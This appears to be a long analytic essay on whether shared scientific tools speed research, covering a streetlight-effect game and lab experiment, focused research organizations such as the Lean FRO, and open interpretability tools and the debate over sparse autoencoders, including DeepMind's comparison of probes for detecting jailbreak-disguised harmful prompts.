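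New words and unfamiliar authors are also imperfect signs of new ideas. Doctors had worried about schistosomiasis long before any of them saw a satellite image, so the question was new to Landsat research but old in medicine. Much of the novelty in these studies could have arrived in this way, with people bringing existing questions to a tool they could finally afford. That would still help an immature field, provided that other fields have questions worth bringing. It is weaker support for the idea that the tool's own observations create new questions. (Whether shared data can also steer researchers towards lesser questions is a separate matter, and these studies did not test it.)

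### Fields with settled methods

Each of these tools went to a field that already agreed on how to use it. Cell biologists of the 1980s had accepted ways to grow and identify a tumour cell. Geneticists knew what it meant to switch off a gene in a mouse, and everyone sees the same forest in a satellite image. The closest case to an immature science is probably Celera's genes, because in 2001 nobody knew what most of them did. But geneticists agreed on what a good answer would look like, and the database Williams used sorted links between genes and traits by how certain they were. The supercomputer users Boudou and McKeon studied, who moved towards newer topics when they got more computing time, also mostly worked in established sciences.

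These results may therefore understate or overstate how much access matters in an immature field. Access might matter more because nobody can predict which newcomer will have the useful question, and an incumbent's experience is worth less. Or it might matter less because some of the gain in these studies depended on trust. ATCC could test a flask of cells and certify what was in it. If researchers can't agree on whether a tool's readings are real, easier access to the tool may only produce more disputed readings.

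## Experiments on whether shared data narrows the search

After Landsat images became cheaper, researchers spread out over more places. But shared data can also draw everyone to the same few projects. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who drops his keys in a dark field but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue that even sensible people with accurate data can crowd into the projects the data covers, because each of them would rather let somebody else explore the others.

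### A game with five projects

Their model is a game in which five players take turns choosing among five projects of unknown value, and can see one another's choices. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody picked. They then choose again, and may copy whoever did best. Players who pick the same project each get its full value, much as two biologists can both build on one published gene.

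Suppose each project is worth 0, 5 or 10, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an untried project is worth 3.5 on average. With no data, all the projects look alike, so the players lose nothing by spreading out to try all five. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. In the second round everyone takes the best project, which is worth about 8.2 on average, so each player earns about 11.7 over the two rounds.

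Now suppose a public database shows in advance that one project is worth 5. A player who takes it twice earns 10. A player who tries an unknown project first earns 1.5 less on average in that round, but has a 0.2 chance of finding a project worth 10. Finding one would add 5 in the second round, so the average gain is only 1. Everyone therefore takes the known project twice, and nobody finds a project worth 10.

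Players have an incentive to free-ride. A player who finds a 10 also earns each of the other four an extra 5, but has no reason to consider that gain when choosing. If four players tried the four unknown projects, the group would average about 11.8, but each of those four would do better to take the 5 and let the others explore.

The result depends on how common 10s are and on what the database reveals. If 10s were more common, individuals would earn more by exploring, and if they were very rare, the group would do better to settle for the 5. Each player earns 20 if the database reveals a 10, and about 11.1 if it reveals a 0. Revealing one project at random would therefore raise average earnings from 11.7 to about 12.6, but lower the chance that anyone finds a 10 from 67% to 50%. That trade might not suit a field that mainly needs breakthroughs.

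### What people did in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online in December 2024, mostly with students. In the main version, 120 people played in groups of five, looking for gems hidden behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. The gems were worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds, the organizers revealed one gem at the start.

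| Gem revealed at the start | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, they estimate that revealing a ruby cut group earnings by about 5%. They also report that it cut the chance of finding the best gem by 56%, though their table shows that this means 56 percentage points. Earnings fell much less than discoveries because a ruby is a decent prize. Players who saw a ruby earned more than the no-data groups in the first round and fell behind only in the second, so a funder who checked after the first round would have concluded that the data helped.

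People also explored more than the model predicts. Purely self-interested players would have ignored the hidden mountains once they saw a ruby, but these groups still tried nearly half of them. The players most comfortable with risk tried them most often.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could profit from it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings. The chance of finding a diamond still fell by about 24 percentage points, though this drop could be random variation. When only the first player could profit, players had to spread out anyway, and the effect disappeared.

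### Early leads in the search for disease genes

Biologists looking for the genetic cause of a disease face a similar choice, with more than 19,000 genes to pick from. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. Researchers followed that lead and did not find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, produced only weak leads. Researchers kept searching more widely and found the cause in 1991.

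To see whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the published evidence. They counted the top 10% of links as breakthroughs and the next 30% as middling. They compared diseases whose strongest known link before 2000 was middling with diseases that had only weak links.

The paper's headline result, based on 3,864 diseases according to its introduction, is that a middling early find made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. But the paper's main table, based on 5,519 diseases, gives 11 points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match a check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. When the sample includes every disease with more than five publications, the difference is 4 points and could easily be due to chance. So the effect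 probably exists for well-studied diseases, but its size is uncertain.

Diseases with middling early leads might also differ in other ways, so the team used biologists' tendency to study a human gene sooner if mice have a version of it. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads. With this method, the estimated effect is far larger, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely. However, the comparison group now includes diseases that had already had their breakthrough by 2000, which would make middling leads look harmful even if they weren't.

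The change over time within each disease is more convincing. After the first middling find, the number of new genes per paper fell by about 24%, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Some of these diseases may have no strong gene to find, in which case giving up the search would do no harm. But even among diseases for which somebody had found a strong gene by 2019, that gene took longer to find when the early lead was middling.

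### Software that works best near known proteins

A tool can have a similar effect by making some projects faster than others. Phaser, a program that crystallographers use to interpret X-ray data, came out in 2003. It uses the known structure of a similar protein as a template. One biologist said this could be up to 100 times faster than the experimental alternative. Phaser doesn't help if nobody has solved the structure of a similar protein.

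Kim (2023), in *Shortcuts to Innovation*, sorted known proteins into 6,944 families and compared the 9% that already had a solved structure to use as a template by 1998 with the rest. After Phaser arrived, the number of new structures in the families with templates rose by 7% relative to the others. The new structures were technically better, with a 14% relative rise in the number that ranked in the top third for accuracy. But they seem to have mattered less, since the number that never led to a paper rose by 9% and those cited by a patent became relatively less common.

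Kim calls this snowballing, because each new structure becomes another template and makes the same family more attractive to study. The comparison can't show whether biologists abandoned other families or just did extra work on the familiar ones. If the work was extra, the field lost little by producing the less important structures. Those structures also had some value, since drug developers need precise structures and DeepMind later trained AlphaFold2 on the whole archive.

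### Genome maps and false leads

The game assumes that the data are correct, but genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease to find genetic differences linked to it, often report false links. Tranchero (2023) found in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* that the average study reported 14 new links between a gene and a disease, of which 12 were probably false because later, larger studies did not confirm them. Drug companies acted on the reports anyway. Patent applications for a given gene and disease more than doubled after a study linked them, and over a third of applications pursued false leads, which rarely produced new drugs or highly cited patents.

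Still, if companies had chosen among the links at random, they would have pursued false ones about 86% of the time, so they must have been fairly good at telling true links from false ones. Companies that had already published research on a gene responded with fewer applications and chose better than companies that hadn't. An immature field has fewer people who can spot false leads, so it may waste more effort on them.

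Better maps can also point research in a useful direction. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, describes a study by Kao of 168 projects that mapped the mutations in particular cancers. Once a map linked a gene to a cancer, companies ran more mid-stage clinical trials on that combination, and those trials were slightly more likely to succeed. Clancy notes that the studies of Phaser and the genome maps do not test for herding directly. They show that tools influence what researchers study, but not that researchers as a group would have found something better elsewhere.

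### How far the game applies to real research

Adding a third round to the numerical example changes the result. A lone explorer still gives up 1.5 in the first round, but would now benefit from a 10 in both later rounds, for an average gain of 2. Somebody would therefore explore, though each player would still prefer someone else to do it. Real fields last for decades, so the two-round game looks too pessimistic. However, a researcher whose grant ends in two years may behave as if there were only two rounds.

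The game also has a fixed list of five projects, so nothing players see can lead them to a new one. Yet finding new options is the main benefit people hope for when they build a tool for an immature field. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data about existing options can narrow a search, but it can't show whether a new instrument would widen the search by revealing options nobody had thought of.

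Players also know the odds, and the projects are unrelated, so a 5 never leads to a 10. In real research, a middling result may be a step towards a better one. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested one version of this and found that a middling gene for one disease was only slightly more likely than a weak one to be a breakthrough for a related disease. That may not hold for methods, which people can keep improving.

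Finally, players without data spread out evenly, which real researchers seldom do. If Kuhn was right that people in a young field mostly collect whatever is easiest to get, they may already be searching in the same places before anyone gives them a database.

### What tool builders can do

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", tools that cover a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project and Landsat. In the numerical example, each player would earn about 16.4 with a database that showed all five projects, far more than with no data. But even a complete list may not lead researchers to study a wider range of topics. Two decades after the genome project, 1% of human genes still received 22% of the papers about genes, because the sequence located the genes without showing which ones were worth studying.

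A builder who can't cover everything could start with the neglected areas. Phaser needs only one solved structure in a protein family, so paying laboratories to solve the first structure in each neglected family would make Phaser useful there too. Spending the same money on a tenth structure in a popular family would add to the crowding.

Funders can also reward exploring. In the example, a bonus of 1 for trying an unknown project in the first round would be enough to get all four tried. The bonuses would cost 4 and raise the group's total earnings from 50 to about 59. Science already gives extra credit to whoever makes a discovery first, as Clancy notes, but this has its own drawbacks and rewards only the explorers who succeed. A funder who wants more exploring would also have to pay for well-run searches that find nothing.

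Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless they point to something very promising. This could make sense inside a company, but it is risky for a public tool. Celera's restrictions on its gene data held back later research, and the builder of a new tool often can't tell whether an early result is middling or excellent. Interpretability researchers, for example, still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are middling or excellent, and sparse autoencoders may have drawn people away from better methods. It seems safer to publish the results and pay some researchers to work on something else.

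## Focused research organizations and their record so far

Even when a funder knows which tool a field needs, universities and companies often have little reason to build it. Focused research organizations (FROs) are time-limited non-profits meant to build such tools.

According to MIT, the idea of focused research organizations (FROs) came from researchers trying to map the brain, most of them in Ed Boyden's MIT laboratory. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to set up 16 FROs for about $1 billion. No such programme followed, so in 2021 Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research to start FROs with private money. They and several colleagues published the case for FROs in *Nature* in 2022.

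### Why FROs look the way they do

Convergent's FROs usually start with $20 million to $50 million, employ 10 to 30 people and last three to seven years. Rodriques and Marblestone put the budget at about ten times a typical academic grant, which is close to what a hardware start-up raises to show that its technology works. A professor can supervise several student projects that each lead to a paper, but a new kind of microscope may need chemists, optical engineers and programmers to work on the same machine for years.

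Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues (2022), in *A New Model for Science*, explain the other features. The time limit keeps the organization from drifting away from its purpose and reassures donors that the founders won't keep asking for money. Numerical milestones keep the team focused and let donors see what they are paying for. They cite Neuropixels, a probe that records the activity of neurons, as a tool that cost far more to develop than sales could earn back, even though thousands of laboratories use it. Another of their examples, the machine-learning software TensorFlow, supports their argument less well, because Google wrote it and gave it away.

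Each team also has to plan for what will happen to its tool after the team disbands. Marblestone and Gamick ask founders from the start whether the tool will need a permanent foundation, a state body or a company (a ".org", a ".gov" or a ".com"). For instance, a foundation might keep a dataset online, while a company might manufacture a machine. FlyBase and EBRAINS show why this is worth settling early.

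### Aims and results

There were three FROs in August 2022. Convergent Research now lists ten in the United States, and it launched two more in Britain in April 2026. Its *About us* page reports almost $400 million raised from more than 30 funders since 2021.

The table lists the aims and results of seven FROs. The results come from Marblestone and Gamick's 2025 article and from *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) December 2025 interview with Marblestone and Rodriques.

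| FRO | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper | New mapping methods |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Analyse proteins on a much larger scale | Methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel |
| Lean FRO | Improve software for checking mathematical proofs | Use by many mathematicians and AI companies |
| EvE Bio | Map which drugs act on which targets in the body | The largest dataset of this kind |
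| [C]Worthy | Build tools for measuring carbon removal by the ocean | A global atlas of how well one removal method would work |
| Cultivarium | Make more kinds of microbes usable in research | An automated laboratory for getting DNA into unfamiliar microbes |
| Forest Neurotech | Build brain devices that use ultrasound | Devices in human studies |

E11 Bio's hundredfold cost reduction is still a target. Marblestone told FAS that the new methods could help make mapping whole mammalian brains affordable, but he did not say how far the cost had fallen. E11 launched in 2022 with a five-year plan, so it should be able to give a figure by about 2027.

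Parallel Squared works on proteomics, the measurement of which proteins a sample contains and how much of each. Laboratories do this with mass spectrometers, expensive machines that sort molecules by weight. If researchers give each sample a slightly different chemical tag, they can run several samples together and separate the results afterwards. Marblestone and Gamick report a nearly 30-fold rise in the number of samples, while Marblestone told FAS that the "cost-performance" of proteomics had improved 27 times. These figures may describe the same advance, but the first counts samples and the second takes cost into account. If a sample needed $10 of machine time and $10 of preparation, running 27 samples at once would cut the cost per sample from $20 to about $10.40, because each one would still need preparing.

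The research organization FutureHouse used EvE Bio's data to develop a chemistry model called ether0, according to a post that Convergent Research shared. But Rodriques co-founded FutureHouse, so this is weaker evidence of demand than use by an unconnected organization would be.

### What the FRO added to Lean

Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. By the time the Lean FRO opened ten years later, volunteers had written a large library of checked mathematics, and in 2022 a group of them had finished checking a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician. Marblestone and Gamick say only that their planning work identified Lean as a useful platform. The FRO gave Lean a full-time team to make it faster and easier to use.

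Lean has become much more important since then because of AI. Language models can write proofs that look convincing but contain mistakes. If a model writes its proof in Lean, the computer rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model. Developers can also train a model by letting it try many proofs and rewarding the ones that pass. Google DeepMind used Lean in its work on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI companies now also use it to check new results. Marblestone told FAS that some companies in this business are worth more than a billion dollars, partly because of such tools. Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, is one of Convergent's funders.

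Lean is probably the portfolio's clearest success, but it is also the tool that had the most users before its FRO existed. People already liked it, as they did GenePattern before caBIG, so its success is only weak evidence that a new organization can invent a tool people like.

Convergent backed Lean to help mathematicians trust one another's proofs, and Lean's use in AI turned out to be a large extra benefit. Advocates of shared tools hope for such benefits, but this one arose in mathematics, the field with perhaps the strictest agreement on what counts as a correct answer.

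### How Convergent looks for bottlenecks

Marblestone and Gamick borrow the idea of a "tech tree" from strategy games, in which players must acquire basic technologies before advanced ones. They look for missing capabilities near the trunk, where one advance could support many others. To find these, their staff hold workshops, commission technical plans and ask scientists which tool would unblock their whole field.

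In April 2025 Convergent Research released the Gap Map, an online guide to bottlenecks in science and the tools that might remove them. Marblestone calls it incomplete and preliminary. He and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that would suit a focused research organization.

Many good projects don't qualify as focused research organizations (FROs). Convergent Research's *Get involved* advises founders that if another kind of organization could do the work without seriously changing its mission, it probably should. Marblestone told FAS that a project is probably not an FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money. Following this rule might have kept caBIG from building its trial software.

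Convergent also uses open calls, because scientists rarely spend time planning a project this large without a real chance of funding. To help judge proposals in the life sciences, FAS and the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which anyone could predict how valuable the proposed projects would be. Comparing those predictions with what the funded projects achieve would show funders whether such forecasts are worth using.

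All these methods depend on scientists knowing what they lack. Biologists who want to measure more proteins can describe the machine they need. In a field with several rival schools, researchers answering a survey might each name the instrument their own school favours, and combining the answers into one map would not settle which answer was right.

### What the founders changed their minds about

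In 2022 Cvitkovic and colleagues wrote that an FRO could change its strategy but that "the goals do not change". It would be judged by whether it met its milestones, and it might lose its funding if it missed them. The founders took this approach from organizations such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, which writes numerical goals into its contracts.

Three years later, Marblestone and Gamick had given up on rigid milestones. They now recommend a clear long-term aim, which they call a "North Star", and shorter-term goals that the team revises several times a year. They also want points at which a team tests whether its basic premise still holds, and closes early if it doesn't. (Convergent's public description, *About Focused Research Organizations*, still promises "pre-specified, quantifiable" milestones.)

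This seems sensible, but it makes an FRO harder to judge from outside. Suppose a team promises to make a measurement a hundred times cheaper, then in its third year decides instead to make it more accurate and only ten times cheaper. The team may have learned what users need, or it may have failed and chosen an easier goal. A funder could tell more easily which had happened if the team published its original goals and its reasons for each change.

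The founders also expected up-front funding to free teams from fundraising, but some FROs needed more money partway through, and raising it quickly was especially hard. Marblestone and Gamick now want to start some projects with just enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. Rodriques thinks many founders take the freedom from fundraising too far. He told FAS that they should publish early and talk to funders even when they don't need money, because both give them feedback. He also treats the original five-year term as a guideline, and would accept three years or seven if the mission needs it.

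A working prototype also turned out not to be enough, because a tool needs users. Each FRO now has a committee of experts to help its tools spread. Recruitment went better than sceptics had predicted, though large technology companies can still outbid FROs for some staff.

### Governments adopt the model, with changes

The British government moved first, through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA worked with Convergent on an open call in 2025. They received nearly 100 applications and invited five teams to a six-month residency to develop their plans. Two of the resulting FROs launched on 21 April 2026, according to a press release from Convergent Research (2026).

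ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) describes two British FROs, Meridial and Echo Labs. Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope that can follow the connections between neurons in a living animal over time. Most maps of these connections show dead tissue at a single moment. Echo Labs received £7 million, well below the usual minimum for an FRO, to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change. Another British FRO, Bind Research, started separately with government and private money. It studies proteins that have no fixed shape, which makes them hard to target with drugs.

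The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended long-term agreements with FROs. The next month, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs". Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years (APS News, 2026), or $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion for all 25. Some would resemble FROs, some would be institutes for open-ended research, and others would start and support new organizations, as Convergent does.

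The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, its version of focused research organizations, in December 2025. It expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but did not open the first competitions, for scientific instruments and quantum components, until May. That month it also renamed the programme X-Labs and promised up to $1.5 billion over ten years. By November NSF had announced five topics but listed no winners.

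X-Labs differs from the original FRO model in that NSF wants the teams to produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will pay to expand. Rodriques had urged the agency to support open-source work and research far from commercial use, because other schemes already help scientists start companies. The case for public funding is also weaker when a tool can attract private investors.

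NSF also ties its funding to milestones, even as Convergent's founders have become less strict about them. The Institute for Progress's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) argues that federal grants with milestones fail to encourage high-risk research. Whether NSF avoids this problem will depend largely on how readily it lets its teams change their goals.

### FROs and AI safety

None of Convergent's twelve FROs has AI safety as its main purpose. The two that Convergent lists under artificial intelligence are E11 Bio, which maps brains, and CHI-FRO, which builds computer models of the human mind.

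Lean has a closer connection, since programmers can use it to prove that software behaves as specified, for example that a program never sends a password to the wrong user. Such proofs could make the computers that run AI more secure, but they require an exact specification of what the software should do, and nobody can yet write one for an honest language model.

The subjects of ARIA's call included mathematics for safe AI. One of the five teams in the residency worked on hardware-enabled governance, meaning building controls into computer chips, for instance so that a regulator could check what the chips are being used for. That team was not one of the two FROs launched in April.

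Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent is considering FROs for controlling AI systems. Convergent's funders include Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which have an interest in AI safety, so anyone with a good proposal would have obvious funders to approach. NSF's five topics do not include AI safety, but NSF asked the public in September 2026 to suggest more.

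### Objections and replies

Nearly all the evidence comes from people with a stake in the model. Marblestone ran Convergent until 1 December 2026, when he became an adviser, and FAS published the original proposal and campaigned for it. UIDP's *Focused Research Organizations* (2025), a summary for universities and companies, is more detached but contains no independent measure of results. Defenders can reply that FROs release their data and methods, so anyone can check them. Marblestone also says that outside experts reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, which is useful, but a review of a plan can't show whether the finished tool helped anyone. A panel like the one that reviewed caBIG could assess the older FROs now.

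There is also no comparison group. At the grant size Rodriques and Marblestone had in mind, $400 million would have paid for roughly 50 to 160 ordinary academic grants, and nobody knows what those would have produced. Failures may also be easy to miss. The 2022 list of FROs included Rejuvenome, a planned seven-year study of ageing in animals, but Convergent's current list does not. Rejuvenome may never have belonged to Convergent, since another organization hosted its website, but a list of current projects may still leave out failed ones. Rodriques says the model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments". NSF could improve the experiment by recording all applicants' scores and later comparing teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost.

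Closing an organization after a few years also disperses the people who understand its tool. UIDP notes that the deadline makes careers less secure and that some projects may need longer. An FRO set up to develop nanopore sequencing, for example, would have closed long before the first commercial machine appeared. From the beginning, Rodriques and Marblestone wanted departing staff to get help, and employees can follow a tool into a company or a new non-profit. A few FROs have become non-profits. If most do, their teams will stay together, but funders will lose some of the benefit of a fixed end date.

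The main objection to using FROs in immature fields is that a team can plan five years of engineering only if it knows what to build. Cvitkovic and colleagues accept that FROs are not for open-ended exploration. Most current FROs measure things that scientists already agree on, such as the amount of a protein or the path of a neuron. CHI-FRO is an exception. It wants to build standard models of the mind, and the Human Brain Project showed how little neuroscientists agree on what such a model should include. Echo Labs may face a similar problem when it tries to measure an ecosystem's "resilience". These two will be a better test of how useful FROs are in young sciences than projects that make proteomics cheaper.

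Marblestone replies that an FRO doesn't need to know which hypothesis is right, because its tool lets a whole field test many of them faster. The Very Large Array and Lean both worked this way, but they served fields that already agreed on what a good result looks like. For broader problems, Rodriques points to the open-ended institutes in the X-Labs proposal, which would bring researchers together without first deciding what they should build. A field that can't yet describe the tool it needs may have to set up one of these institutes before an FRO.

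## Open interpretability tools and the research they produced

Interpretability researchers have been building shared tools for several years without first agreeing on methods. Companies, universities, a government agency and AI safety donors have funded these tools, most of which are free. They are a useful test of whether shared tools speed up alignment research. Some made a new method, the sparse autoencoder, very easy to try, and enough people have tried it to learn a good deal about how well it works.

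### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. People who use ChatGPT or Claude see only the output text, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect its activations, though they need software to do so.

One such program is TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers save, edit, remove or replace any activation while the model runs. To test whether a certain layer stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, you can overwrite its activation with one from a sentence about the Colosseum and see whether the model now answers "Rome". Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, created TransformerLens. Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability*, a guide for programmers, calls it the de facto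 standard and counts more than 2,900 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars are bookmarks and show interest rather than use. TransformerLens' *Gallery* of research includes a 2023 paper in which Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The largest open-weight models don't fit on most universities' machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps some of them running on shared computers at the University of Illinois. A $9 million NSF grant to Northeastern University funds the project. Researchers write an experiment with nnsight, a free library that does much the same job as TransformerLens, test it on a small model, and then change one setting to run the same code on a large one. Some experiments take a fraction of a second, so many people can share one copy of a model. According to NDIF's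 *The Fabric*, users of the shared computers need an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware.

According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service offers free access to models as large as DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters), and people who used NDIF or nnsight have published more than 110 papers. But NDIF's list of research using the service has only 32 entries. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what the shared computers made possible, since much of the other work could have run elsewhere. Even 32 papers would help with the problem that led to the service, which is a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) found this gap in a survey of the machine-learning literature in *NNsight and NDIF*.

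### How a sparse autoencoder works

Looking at one neuron at a time reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model keeps track of more concepts than it has neurons in a layer. It would then have to represent each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers in the activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

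1. Take an activation x. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, x is a list of 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wx + b). With 32 features for every number in x, f has 73,728 entries. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and after training perhaps 100 of the entries are above zero for any given x.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the feature's value in f determines how much of that direction to add. The columns together form the "dictionary".
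4. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations. The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalizes active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between them.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild x perfectly by adding 3 times (1, 0) to 4 times (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 times (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second option, which has only one active feature, because its penalty is lower. If the model really uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent, say, French text, then the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses. But the formula rewards only accuracy and a small number of active features, and researchers hope that the model's own concepts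 achieve both.

Researchers usually take each feature to stand for one concept. To identify the concept, they or a language model read the passages that activate the feature most and write a label, such as "online scams". The label may be wrong, and a feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present. For example, a feature for dogs might stay at zero when the text mentions a German shepherd, because a more specialized feature activates instead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a feature can have a sensible label, or be useful for changing a model's behaviour, without being part of how the model normally computes its answers.

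### The wave of shared dictionaries

In 2023, two teams trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found recognizable features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. By 2024, researchers had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Every layer of every model needs its own dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train one for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, so covering all 26 layers would take about 13 days. Larger models take far more computing, but copying a finished dictionary takes almost none, so sharing makes good economic sense. In 2024 Bloom, Tigges, Duong and Chanin released SAELens, a library for training dictionaries and loading other people's, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, for free. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* invited people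 to explore them, without writing any code, on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature and see what activates it.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2, and turned it into a game whose players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons do. About half of these scored better than GPT-4's, according to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game to serve researchers, and Neuronpedia announced that it would shift its focus to sparse autoencoders, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. By March 2025 the site held more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models.

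Today Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of data, including dictionaries from OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University and several individuals. Its backers include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has never had a way to earn money, and Decode, the non-profit that runs it, also asks the public for donations.

In May 2025 Anthropic released free code for tracing how features affect one another. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a network from its input. If you ask a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the code draws a graph in which a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to produce "Austin". Users can then change a feature's value to see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to two of the company's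 research fellows, working with Decode, and notes that its graphs for Gemma relied on transcoders from Gemma Scope. Lin, Chanin and Hanna's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) describes how researchers at Meta and Fudan have since extended the code. So one shared tool made another easier to build, much as the limits of one laboratory instrument led to the next in Krauss's examples.

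### Google DeepMind's negative results

Most early studies judged sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) points out that few had rigorously compared them with simpler methods.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, published such a comparison. They tried to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with kinds of jailbreak not in the training set. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The alternative used one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected this to work better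 on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors using a single feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. Detectors using about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

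The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of x, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting the data may have made the comparison harder for the autoencoders, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on question marks too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well. They also found that sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought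 no consistent improvement.

Smith and colleagues had also seen other teams get poor results using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. They decided to make basic research on the method a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

### What defenders replied

Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used sparse autoencoders to find and edit circuits, thought this was the wrong test because even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. A probe trained on labelled examples is already very good at finding a concept that people can define in advance. Nanda answered that the decision was based on many disappointments, not just this one, and that if the method were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

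Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe needs. Marks and colleagues had shown that if a program guesses people's jobs from their biographies and relies partly on gender, a person can pick out the gender features and switch them off without any examples labelled by gender. But Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made the result less impressive. The argument could still be right for harder cases, such as telling whether a model is reporting what it believes or what it thinks the user believes.

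By the end of the exchange, the two sides held fairly similar views. One of the DeepMind researchers described sparse autoencoders as something like a clustering algorithm, helpful for suggesting hypotheses but unlikely to reveal the "true" concepts in a model, and Marks agreed. Many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders because they hoped for much more, a complete list of everything a model represents.

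### Work since then

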